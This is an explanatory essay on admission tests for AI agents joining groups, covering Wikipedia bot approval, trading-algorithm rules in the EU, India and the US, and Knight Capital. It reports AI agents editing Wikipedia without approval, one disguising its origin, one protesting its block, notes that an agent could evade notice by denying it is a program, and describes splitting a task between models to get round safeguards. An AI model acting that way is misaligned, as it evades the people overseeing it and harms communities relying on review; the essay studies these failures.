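# Admission tests for AI agents joining markets, platforms and teams

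## What an admission test for an AI agent measures

An admission test is a check that an AI agent must pass before joining a group of people, machines or both. Whoever runs the test can refuse the agent. Financial exchanges test trading algorithms this way, regulators test driverless cars, and Wikipedia's volunteers test the bots that edit its articles. Some admission tests establish only that the agent does its job. More ambitious tests forecast a collective outcome, meaning a result of the whole group, such as price levels, traffic flow or the quality of articles.

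An AI agent is a program that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, divides the loop into three steps. The program plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the result, then repeats. In most new agents a large language model does the planning, but self-driving cars and rule-based automation run loops too. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It would treat a population of trading algorithms as a society of the firms behind them, because the programs only execute strategies that people wrote. The narrower definition matters little for admission, since a fixed strategy can move prices just as a flexible one can.

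An agent joins a group when its actions begin to affect what the other members do or know, and theirs begin to affect it. They can affect one another through a message, a request to another program, a shared file that they read and write, a price that every seller sees, or a lane of traffic. A commercial chatbot that serves a billion people in separate conversations has not joined a group in this sense, because those conversations do not influence one another. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The gatekeeper is the body that decides whether to admit the agent, such as a platform, an exchange or a regulator.

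### Three questions at the gate

A gatekeeper can ask who runs an agent, whether the agent works, and how the group will perform once the agent joins. Documents mostly establish who runs it, and testing the agent alone can establish whether it works. To predict how the group will perform, the gatekeeper has to test the agent with the group or a realistic copy of it.

An agent that works well alone may work less well with others, and a test it takes alone won't reveal this. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone with the full map. Then it got the same information as two maps, each with about half the cells hidden, and had to combine them. Finally, the researchers gave one of the two maps to the model and the other to an independent copy of it, and let the two communicate freely. The second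 step separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. Nearly every model did reliably worse with the partner than alone. In one failed run, one copy gave coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves by construction that two agents can each be safe on every input and still be unsafe as a pair, so certifying each agent as safe does not certify the group. In a 2024 experiment described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), Jones and colleagues tried to produce code with security holes using a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters gave the hard but innocent-looking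 parts to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

Tests of agents in groups were scarce when these warnings appeared. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, listed the lack of multi-agent benchmarks as one reason economists cannot yet treat AI agents like human ones. Part of the obstacle is commercial, because rival developers would have to bring their agents to the same test and they have secrets to protect. More tests have appeared since. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of security in multi-agent systems, found 44 works devoted mainly to evaluation. But 42 of them fix the group's membership before the run begins, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under a single administrator. In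 security, at least, researchers now test groups fairly often but almost never test what happens when an outside agent joins one.

### The marginal effect

Let S be the present membership, i the candidate, and W the collective outcome, expressed as a number where higher is better. The marginal effect of the candidate is the outcome with the agent present minus the outcome without it:

W(S with i) − W(S)

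*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* and *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, both from 1999, use this subtraction to train agents. Each agent's reward is the group's reward minus what the group would have received with that agent's action blanked out. This is called "wonderful life" utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. The 1999 calculation leaves everybody else's actions as they were and doesn't estimate how the others would have behaved in the agent's absence. That shortcut is sensible for training but works poorly for admission, because sellers reprice and drivers change lanes when somebody new arrives, and those reactions may be most of the effect. W(S with i) therefore has to mean the result after the others have adjusted.

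Somebody also has to choose W, and the choice is partly political. If every seller's agent in a market keeps its price high, W goes up if it measures sellers' profits and down if it measures buyers' savings. Hammond and colleagues class collusion as a failure because the agents cooperate successfully where the rest of society wanted them to compete.

To illustrate the formula, suppose n identical agents share one resource, together produce W(n) = 10n − n², and split the total equally.

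| Agents inside | Total, W(n) | Added by the last to enter | Share of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +9 | 9 |
| 2 | 16 | +7 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | +5 | 7 |
| 4 | 24 | +3 | 6 |
| 5 | 25 | +1 | 5 |
| 6 | 24 | −1 | 4 |

The first agent adds 9, the fifth adds 1 and the sixth subtracts 1. All six agents are identical, so whether one passes depends on how many are already inside. Each would score 9 in a solo trial. The sixth operator still applies because its agent earns 4, as the last column shows, rather than nothing. The five earlier agents each drop from 5 to 4, so together they lose 5, which is more than the newcomer gains.

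*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven small language models, which decided each round whether to draw on a resource that could serve only some of them. A mixed population that adapted to experience hardly ever overloaded the resource when it could serve well over half of the agents. When it could serve fewer than half, the same kind of population overloaded it more often than identical agents that flipped a weighted coin. With room for only one agent, the most successful type made the winning choice in 84% of rounds, while the system overloaded in about 92% of them. The coin-flipping agents had an advantage, however, because Johnson set the coin's weight to the ratio of capacity to population, and the models knew neither number.

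In a companion experiment, the agents did know both. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran groups of three or four commercial models and recorded overload in 72.5% of rounds for larger models and 53.8% for smaller ones. Deciding by weighted coin flips would have produced overload in 26% to 31% of rounds. They warn that the runs with larger and smaller models differed in other ways, so the ranking by size is uncertain. The models also had instructions to maximise their own payoff and none to protect the system. That goal may explain as much of the gap between the models and the coins as any lack of skill does, but an operator's agent will normally have a similar goal.

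A gatekeeper rarely knows the exact membership an agent will meet, because members come and go. It therefore first needs the expected value of the agent's marginal effect over likely memberships. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) describes a procedure that comes close to measuring this. The tester draws a task and a competent team at random, removes one member at random, puts the candidate in the empty place and records the team's score. The tester then does the same with a rival candidate, repeats both runs many times, and prefers the candidate with the higher total. This comparison suits a coach with a place to fill. For admission, the second run should leave the place empty, because the alternative to admitting an agent is often to admit nobody.

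An admission test needs to estimate the chance of a large loss as well as the average marginal effect. The chance of a large loss is the probability that the marginal effect falls below the lowest level the group can tolerate. In the invented example, a newcomer joining n agents adds 9 − 2n. If the gatekeeper is sure there will be four agents inside, the newcomer adds 1. If there will be either one or seven, with equal chances, the newcomer adds 7 or takes away 5, which also averages 1. Most gatekeepers would treat these two cases differently.

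Results can vary widely even when the membership stays the same. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the arrangement of agents affects safety and fairness, reports a system in which several copies of a small Llama model handled decisions in sequence. Changing only their order shifted the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. A single trial in one order would therefore have been a poor guide to the system's approval rate in other orders.

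### Four tools, and what they leave to monitoring

Gatekeepers have four main tools, and most real schemes combine several. One is the sandbox trial, which puts the candidate in an isolated test environment where its mistakes harm nobody. The trial's value depends on the test population, meaning the other agents or people the gatekeeper tests the candidate with. An organisation that cannot get access to its future counterparts can build plausible stand-ins, but Reid and colleagues caution that the results then depend heavily on its guesses about how those counterparts work.

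Staged deployment admits the agent to the real group in steps, and each wider permission depends on the agent's record at the previous step. Because the other members are real, any damage the agent does during the test is real too. A good record at a small scale can also mislead, as it would in the invented example, where the first five entrants all do some good.

A licence is permission that the gatekeeper grants on stated conditions and can withdraw. One natural condition is that the operator must report any material change, meaning a change to the agent large enough that earlier test results no longer apply.

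An identity check establishes who runs an agent and what it may do on that person's behalf. It does not test the agent's behaviour, and by itself it cannot predict the group's results. The other tools still depend on it, because revoking a licence achieves little if the operator can bring the same agent back under a new name.

An admission decision comes before entry and relies on a forecast. Monitoring begins after entry and tracks what the group actually does, so it can catch problems that an admission test missed. Stock exchanges, for instance, use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too sharply. But monitoring is a weak substitute for an admission test when damage lasts. Yang and colleagues stress that removing a compromised agent does not repair the damage it has already passed on to shared memory, credentials or agents it created.

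The agent's effect is also hard to measure after admission, because the gatekeeper can observe W(S with i) but no longer W(S). If prices rise in the month after a new pricing agent arrives, the cause may be the agent or wholesale costs. Admitting the agent in some regions or weeks but not others restores part of the comparison, which is a good reason to plan the stages of a deployment with measurement in mind.

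### Two errors and who pays for them

A gatekeeper can err by admitting a harmful agent or by refusing a useful one. A stricter pass mark makes the first error rarer but the second more common, so reducing both requires a better test.

When a harmful agent gets in, the other members, or sometimes outsiders, suffer most of the harm. The operator may even benefit. Reid and colleagues observe that when pricing agents collude, the firms that deployed them typically benefit and consumers pay. Such an operator has little reason to disclose problems with its agent, although it probably knows the agent better than anyone else does.

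When the gatekeeper refuses a useful agent, the operator loses income, and the people the agent would have served lose its help without knowing it. Accident reports don't record these losses, so a regulator will hear about every admitted agent that does damage but seldom about a refused one that would have helped. This pushes the regulator towards refusal. A platform that collects a fee from each member has the opposite incentive.

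Both errors lower the total in the invented example. A gatekeeper that relies on solo trials sees a score of 9 every time, and if it keeps admitting agents until ten are inside, the total falls to 0. A gatekeeper that stops at three gets a total of 21, when admitting two more would raise it to 25. But the three agents already inside earn 7 each and would earn only 5 each if two more joined. If their operators control admission, they have a reason to stop admitting agents while new arrivals would still raise the total.

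## Trial edits for bots on Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has made bots pass an admission test for about two decades, and volunteers who edit the same articles decide which bots to admit. These bots are programs that make edits, such as repairing links, archiving old discussions and undoing vandalism, without a person deciding on each change. The volunteers have less reason than rival sellers to keep newcomers out, since nobody pays them by the edit and a good bot saves them dull work.

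### From request to revocation

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy puts the Bot Approvals Group, a public committee of experienced volunteers, in charge of admitting bots. An operator first creates a separate account for the bot, with a name that shows it is automated, and links that account to their own. The operator then files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do. Operators need to be editors in good standing, with experience of the kind of work they want to automate. Each operator is responsible for everything their bot does and must repair any damage.

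In the request, the operator has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, that it won't waste computing resources, and that other editors want the task done. To show that editors want it, the operator links to a discussion in which they agreed on it. Agreement among a few people on a quiet page has often led to trouble later, so the committee frequently asks operators to advertise the request wherever the bot's work would have an effect. These discussions are the closest the process comes to assessing a collective outcome. Editors who know the area argue about whether automating the task would improve the encyclopedia, and they can take into account what other bots and people already do there, but nobody calculates the bot's marginal effect.

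If the request looks sound, a committee member usually approves a short trial and sets its terms, because the policy doesn't set how many clean edits a bot must make to be trusted. The operator supervises the bot, reviews its edits and corrects its mistakes. The bot has to run slowly enough for other people to review the edits too. They comment on the results, and the committee can extend the trial if problems turn up. This staged deployment can take place on the real encyclopedia because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, so an editor can undo a bad edit in seconds. The same approach is riskier where mistakes are harder to reverse, as with trades on an exchange, or impossible to reverse, as with car crashes.

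The committee can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks, especially when it trusts the operator. It can also reject commonly refused tasks without a trial.

Each approval covers one task. A bot with permission to remove deleted categories from articles needs new permission before it removes deleted files. Operators may fix bugs and make small improvements freely, but they should discuss larger changes first. Whether a change is material therefore depends mainly on the bot's task, and much less on how much of its code has changed.

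*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes one application for bot approval. In February 2013 Adam Shoreland, an employee of the Wikimedia organisation in Berlin, asked to give a bot called Addbot a new task. Each article used to contain a hidden list of links to the same article in other languages. A central database, Wikidata, had begun to hold those links instead, and Addbot would delete from each article the links that Wikidata already contained. It was the 32nd task Shoreland had proposed for Addbot. Committee members discussed the plan and approved a full run within two days. Shoreland also sought approval from other language editions and kept a public list of where the bot had permission to run.

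By convention, any bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless the committee has explicitly allowed more. Unsupervised bots should not make context-sensitive changes, which normally need human judgement. Correcting spelling is one example, because a misspelling may be part of a quotation. Exceptions are possible if the operator can demonstrate that the bot will make no wrong corrections, or if the community agrees to let it run anyway. Bots that revert vandalism are allowed to run because the community has accepted their rate of mistaken reverts.

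Once the committee approves a task, the bot's account normally receives a "bot" flag. The flag loosens some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the list of recent changes by default. People therefore look at a bot's edits less closely just as it starts to run at full speed, so catching its mistakes depends heavily on the trial and on later complaints.

Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, strays outside its approved task or has no approval at all. Editors can also ask for a bot to be re-examined, which may lead to new conditions or the loss of its approval. The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. Driving without one gets a person into trouble even if they drive well, and having one "still doesn't give you the right to run over people". Approval is narrower than a driving licence, however, because it covers only a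 specific task, while a licensed driver can go almost anywhere.

### When approved bots undo one another

Because the committee approves bots one task at a time, two bots could each pass and still undo each other's work. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, looked for such conflicts in thirteen language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They identified 1,549 bots and counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times during the decade, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Bots reverted other bots an average of 185 times on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 times on German Wikipedia.

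Bots also edit far more than people do, which explains much of the gap. On English Wikipedia, about 0.2% of bots' edits reverted another bot, compared with 7.9% of humans' edits that reverted another human. More worryingly, among pairs with at least one revert between them, 46% of English bot pairs had reverted each other, compared with 9% of human pairs. These reverts were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years.

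Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that slightly different naming rules across editions led the bots to make conflicting edits, and that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Taha Yasseri, one of the four authors, explained in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* that this had come as a surprise because the bots followed the same rules and served the same goal, unlike trading programs, whose operators want to profit at one another's expense.

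Geiger and Halfaker doubted that the reverts were fights. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They took samples and read the edit summaries, approval requests and discussions around them. When they recognised a type of work, they searched the whole collection for its typical edit summary and checked a random sample of the matches by hand. Two kinds of link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

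One of their examples concerns the article on relations between Japan and the United States. On Wikipedia, a redirect is a page that forwards readers from an alternative title to the main one. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash in its title. An older redirect now led to another redirect, so a bot called Xqbot pointed it straight at the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot, running the same code as Xqbot, pointed the redirect back to the original title. By the usual measure DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, although both bots had correctly updated the redirect after an editor renamed the article.

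Between 5 and 25 March 2013, Addbot undid 146,614 edits that other bots had made on English Wikipedia, following a plan the community had approved the month before. Treating every revert as an attack would wrongly make Addbot the most aggressive bot in the site's history.

Other figures support the milder reading. In articles, 93.9% of reverts drew no revert in return, and the median revert came 62 days after the edit it undid. Only 1.48% belonged to exchanges in which two bots reverted each other more than twice on the same article. A few of these were real conflicts, and in the two most extreme cases, the same two bots each reverted the other 41 times on a single article.

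Sorting maintenance from conflict takes judgement. Geiger and Halfaker had both contributed to Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts it. That experience helped them understand the edits, but may also have made them charitable in classifying them. They did publish their data and code, and the redirect example shows why counting reverts alone is misleading. The two groups of researchers also disagree less than the press coverage of "bot wars" implied, since Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict they had observed stopped after Wikidata took over the links between languages in 2013.

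A smaller concern is that some approved bots did come into conflict, reverting each other's edits, and a short trial would probably not have revealed this. If the other bot takes a month or two to reach the same article, a trial of a few days ends before the first revert. Reviewers would see edits that are correct under the new bot's rules, with no sign that they are wrong under another bot's. Public discussion is the better safeguard here, because the other bot's owner can object before the new bot runs. Geiger and Halfaker suggest that firmer approval procedures may have reduced conflict over time. As possible evidence, they note that the median delay before a revert on English Wikipedia rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 in 2016. Removing years-old links would also have lengthened the delay, and they don't separate the two causes.

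Reverts are a poor measure of W, the collective outcome. Neither study estimated whether a given bot made articles better or worse. Some of the harm that earlier researchers had linked to approved bots fell on people, so it left few traces in fights between bots. Anti-vandalism bots were reverting newcomers' first contributions. A trial might find that 99 of a bot's 100 reverts removed vandalism, and reviewers would reasonably approve the bot. If the hundredth revert drives away someone who would have edited for years, the trial does not measure that loss, which grows with every article the bot patrols.

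### An agent that never applied

This process assumes that operators ask for approval, but in March 2026 one did not. English Wikipedia already had a guideline against using large language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Wikipedian newsletter's *TomWikiAssist* reports that a new user of that name began editing pages on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March. The user was an AI agent whose operator, the technology chief of a financial software company, had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent chose the articles itself and published its changes without human approval. The new articles it created included "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", according to the agent's blog,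 quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

The account edited at about the pace of a person, so its speed did not reveal that it was a bot. On 6 March, the volunteers who check every new article on the site flagged its writing as machine-made. According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed first. When editors raised the matter, the agent disclosed that it ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and added a notice to its user page. Another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, then blocked it as an unapproved bot.

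It is unclear how long the agent had gone unnoticed. The Wikipedian's dates allow for less than a week, but the agent's own blog, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), describes weeks of editing "at scale", which is also hard to reconcile with a human pace. Neither publication gives the number of edits.

Missing approval was enough to justify the block, so no one had to find that the edits were bad. These accounts contain only two assessments of the edits. The Wikipedian calls the "Long Bets" article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one, and the agent itself insisted on its blog that its edits were accurate and cited sources.

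Within a week Lebleu returned to the account's discussion page, which blocked users can normally still edit, and asked what the agent had been for. It answered at length a day later and named a person as its operator. As the exchange soured, the agent posted a formal complaint there, objecting that an editor had called it a slur and describing requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. Editors then blocked it from the discussion page too. The agent continued on its blog, where it called the block fair and the questioning hostile, and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own initiative. Gizmodo reports that the operator admitted he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience.

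A second case began on 19 March, before the first was settled, when editors reported an account called HermeneuticMind to the administrators. It was adding machine-written text to a range of articles, ignoring warnings, and connecting through home internet addresses that disguised where it came from. The account stopped without an announcement or complaint, and administrators blocked it.

On 20 March the community adopted a stricter rule that Lebleu had proposed. Editors may no longer use large language models to generate or rewrite article content. They may still use the models to help with translation, and to suggest changes to their own writing if the model adds no content of its own. Library Learning Space (2026) gives the vote as 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions overwhelming support in a discussion among more than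 40 editors, which fits that count.

The approval process failed to stop TomWikiAssist mainly because bots go through the request and trial only if their operators declare them. People can start editing without either. After four days and ten edits, an ordinary account can even rename most articles, and a program can meet that threshold as easily as a person can. A better trial would not stop an agent that signs up and writes like a human editor, because the agent would never take it.

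The old arrangement worked because bots tended to be conspicuous. Under the policy, bots get special treatment because they edit quickly, each edit gets less scrutiny, and they can do damage if they malfunction. A person who edits at bot-like speed may also have to apply for approval, so speed helped editors detect bots whose operators had not disclosed them. After the incident, some editors argued that existing rules on bot-like editing already covered AI agents. The policy does require approval for automated editing at any speed, but it doesn't help editors notice an agent that edits slowly.

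TomWikiAssist was noticed because it wrote whole new articles, which volunteers routinely check, and wrote them in a recognisable style. It also said it was a program when asked. A later agent could avoid being noticed in these ways by making small changes to existing articles, writing better and denying that it was a program.

The agent would almost certainly not have passed if its operator had applied. The operator has to state precisely what the bot will do, and "contribute to whatever seems interesting" is not a precise task. Choosing and summarising sources without supervision also depends far more on context than correcting spelling does. The procedure assumes a program with one narrow job, so that a sample of its edits resembles the edits to come. A general-purpose agent can do well on fifty trial edits about forecasting and then start editing articles on medicine, which the trial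 didn't cover.

The new rule refuses the main thing these agents would offer, written content, rather than trying to fix the trial for them. There is a reasonable case for this, because Wikipedia depends on volunteers to check other people's work and their attention is scarce. Lebleu told Adair that an agent running around the clock can cause disruption on a far larger scale than a human editor can. One agent that writes passable articles may do little harm, but several hundred equally competent ones could use up the reviewers' time, the same crowding as in the invented example. But the ban also shuts out any agent that would have improved the encyclopedia. According to *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales thought in June 2026 that agents could still alert editors to obscure news, but he ruled out letting them edit directly because they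 were not trustworthy enough.

A ban still depends on somebody recognising the agent. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits by OpenAI's agents, made without the disclosure and approval that its projects require. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some of the edits were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Most were tests on practice pages that ordinary readers don't see, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The agents may have strained Wikimedia more by reading than by editing. They sent millions of automated requests, which possibly contributed to a partial outage of one Wikimedia service in May. Bot approval covers actions that leave a record, such as editing a page or uploading a file, so an agent can strain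 the site by reading without ever having to apply.

### Vouching in place of a test

Some open-source software projects, which face a similar flood of machine-written contributions, now require a trusted member to vouch for a newcomer before they can contribute. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal application Ghostty, released a tool for this called Vouch in early 2026. A project keeps a public list of people its members have vouched for or denounced, and can automatically reject contributions from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. Hashimoto argued that the effort of understanding a program and writing a change used to discourage careless contributors, and that AI tools have removed most of that effort. Vouching is much less work for reviewers than a trial, and it leaves no open entrance for a slow, undeclared agent. But the member who vouches is judging a person, usually from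 past dealings, and that person can later hand the account to any agent. Vouching can also exclude capable newcomers who know nobody in the project and never find someone to vouch for them.

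## Tests and licences for trading algorithms

Trades on an exchange are much harder to undo than edits on Wikipedia, because someone else now owns the shares and may have sold them on. European law therefore requires tests before a trading algorithm reaches the live market. A program counts as a trading algorithm if it decides at least one detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even if a person approves every order before it leaves the firm. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's securities markets authority, treats professional trading without algorithms as the exception today.

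### Who runs the tests in the European Union

Two European Commission regulations have applied since 2018. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers the firms that trade, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, covers exchanges and similar trading venues.

A firm first sets out how it will develop and test its algorithms. Its method must ensure that an algorithm does nothing unintended, follows the exchange's rules, keeps working when markets are under stress and doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, such as a flood of mistaken orders that causes sudden price swings. Someone chosen by senior management then authorises the launch, so the first approval comes from a person working for the firm that hopes to profit from the algorithm.

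A conformance test checks whether the algorithm can communicate properly with the exchange's computers. The firm must run it on a test system that the exchange provides. There the algorithm submits, changes and cancels orders, and has to cope when its data feed drops out or the exchange suspends a share. The firm repeats the test before any substantial update and when the exchange makes a material change to its own systems. Passing does not show that the strategy is sensible, since an algorithm that would sell at any price could pass if it sent its orders in the right form.

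The firm also has to test the algorithm's behaviour in an environment separate from the live market. It can build this environment itself or use one from an exchange, a broker or a software vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. Each exchange has to offer its members either dummy securities to practise on or a simulation that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, but members don't have to use either.

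The algorithm goes live within limits that the firm has set beforehand. These cap the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. In its explanatory notes, the Commission calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage. This is a form of staged deployment, but RTS 6 does not specify figures for the limits or a standard that the algorithm must meet before the firm relaxes them.

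Once a year the firm runs stress tests to check whether its trading systems can handle twice the highest number of messages sent and received in the previous six months, and twice the highest trading volume in that period. ESMA acknowledges that the volume test is harder to carry out, because it has to cover everything from generating an order to processing the finished trade. Both tests measure capacity, so a firm could pass them even if its algorithm made a falling market fall faster.

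Under Article 10 of RTS 7, before a member deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, the exchange must have the member certify that it has tested the algorithm to avoid creating or worsening disorderly trading, and explain how it did the testing. The exchange doesn't have to check whether the method was adequate or what the test found. The member also reviews itself each year, through a report that its risk managers write, its auditors examine and its senior managers approve.

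An exchange can refuse to admit a firm. It assesses every prospective member's order controls, key staff qualifications and conformance testing. It reassesses members each year according to the risk they pose, and can suspend or expel those that fall short. But these assessments mainly cover the firm, which may run many algorithms and replace them often.

Leaving the tests to firms makes some sense. A firm would be reluctant to show a profitable strategy to outsiders, and it usually loses money when its algorithm goes wrong, which gives it a reason to test properly. But other traders bear part of the harm, so the firm will tend to test less than would be best for the market as a whole.

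### When a changed algorithm needs a new test

Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, but the rules long left firms to decide what counts as material. A non-binding ESMA briefing of 26 February 2026 defines a change as material if it may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. ESMA says firms should consider a new test when they change how the algorithm sets prices or quantities, use it in a new market, move the threshold of a safety control, replace a data supplier or retrain a machine-learning component.

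Retraining belongs on the list because it can change what a program does without anyone rewriting its code. A machine-learning model contains numbers that determine how it responds to data, and retraining adjusts them to fit newer data. Afterwards, the model may buy in conditions where it used to sell. Wikipedia's focus on a bot's task would not cover this change, since a trading algorithm can keep the same task and still become a different algorithm for the purposes of a test.

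Small adjustments are harder to police because, as ESMA warns, a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm recalibrates an algorithm every week, and each time its typical order grows by 1%. No single week's change seems to warrant a new test, but after a year the orders are about 68% larger. To catch this, the firm would have to compare each version with the last one it tested rather than with the previous week's.

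Before it can decide whether an algorithm has changed, a firm also has to decide what counts as one algorithm. ESMA complains that some firms treat trading in many securities on many exchanges as a single strategy, so one test covers too much. It also complains that others claim to have thousands of strategies, which makes it hard for a supervisor to compare them. The briefing defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour. This definition still leaves plenty of room for judgement, and the firm makes the first judgement.

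The underlying EU trading rules don't mention AI specifically. ESMA recommends that supervisors look at how firms have considered AI in their annual reviews, and expects each firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before certain high-risk systems go on the market, but it does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk. The list of high-risk systems comes up for review every year.

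### India's register of algorithms

India gives its exchanges a larger role. The securities regulator's circular, SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), covers ordinary investors whose programs send orders through a connection to their broker. It was due to take effect in August 2025, but SEBI (2025) postponed it twice because brokers and software vendors needed more time. Under the second extension, brokers who were ready could start in October while the others met a series of deadlines. The framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

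A broker needs the exchange's approval for each algorithm it offers and for any change to it. The exchange gives the algorithm an identifier, which the broker attaches to every order the algorithm sends. If something goes wrong, the exchange can trace the orders to one algorithm and stop only that algorithm with a kill switch. SEBI also requires exchanges to write a standard procedure for testing algorithms, run simulation tests on all of them and monitor their behaviour. This gate is stronger than the European one in an important respect, because someone other than the algorithm's owner has to test it. Its strength in practice depends on the tests, which SEBI has left the exchanges to design.

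Investors who write their own algorithms have to register one only if it sends more than ten orders a second to an exchange, according to *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, Finsec Law Advisors' summary of the standards that the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) published in May 2025. Brokers monitor order speeds and must reject orders above that limit unless they come from a registered algorithm. Orders below the limit still carry a tag, but it is a standard code that marks them as algorithmic without identifying a particular program, according to the NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025).

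The threshold sensibly spares hobbyists from paperwork, since one slow program can do little damage. It is less suited to many slow programs acting together. If a thousand investors each asked the same chatbot for a trading script, they might get very similar ones. At nine orders a second each, those scripts could send 9,000 orders a second in response to the same price movement, and none of them would need registration.

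Such investors are also exempt from the monthly mock trading sessions that brokers and software providers must attend. The NSE reasons that any profit or loss belongs to the investor, and that managing the risk is the broker's job. But the exchange can't tell from an investor's profit or loss how the orders affect other traders.

SEBI also divides algorithms into "white box" algorithms, whose logic the user can see and replicate, and "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user doesn't know and can't replicate. An agent that relied on a large language model to choose its trades would almost certainly count as a black box.

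Anyone who provides a black box algorithm has to register with SEBI as a research analyst, the licence for people who publish recommendations on securities. This is reasonable, because a customer who can't inspect the logic is trusting the provider's judgement, much like somebody following a share tip. The provider must also keep a detailed research report on each algorithm and, if the logic changes, register it as a new algorithm with a new report. But the provider only has to confirm to the exchange that the report exists. SEBI's circular doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a model retrained on another month of prices counts as having new logic.

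Disclosing an algorithm's logic protects the customer more than it protects the market. A white box algorithm is by definition easy to copy, so a popular one may lead thousands of investors to buy and sell at the same moments. SEBI nevertheless tells exchanges to offer faster registration for some types, such as execution algorithms, which it groups with white boxes. An admission test concerned with collective outcomes would include the expected number of users, and might be stricter with a widely used transparent strategy than with a secret one that has a single user.

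### A licence for the developer

Since January 2017, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has required people to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. They must also pass the Series 57 examination, which has fifty multiple-choice questions, mostly about the rules of trading. A junior programmer who only helps to write the code generally doesn't need to take it.

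The licence means that someone behind each algorithm should know what market manipulation is, and it gives FINRA a person to discipline if something goes wrong. It requires no test of the program. A developer who knows every rule can still write a faulty algorithm, and keeps the same licence however often the algorithm changes. For agents that retrain themselves or write their own code, it may also become hard to say which person was primarily responsible for the design.

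### Knight Capital's eighth server

Testing a program is of limited use if the firm then runs a different one. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled a case brought by the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes how this happened by accident on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote new code for its router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different markets. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had not used since 2003 but had left on its servers. The developers reused an old switch, which activated the new function where the new code was installed but activated Power Peg where the old code remained.

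Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted these shares and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg was not in use at the time, so nobody noticed that the change had broken it.

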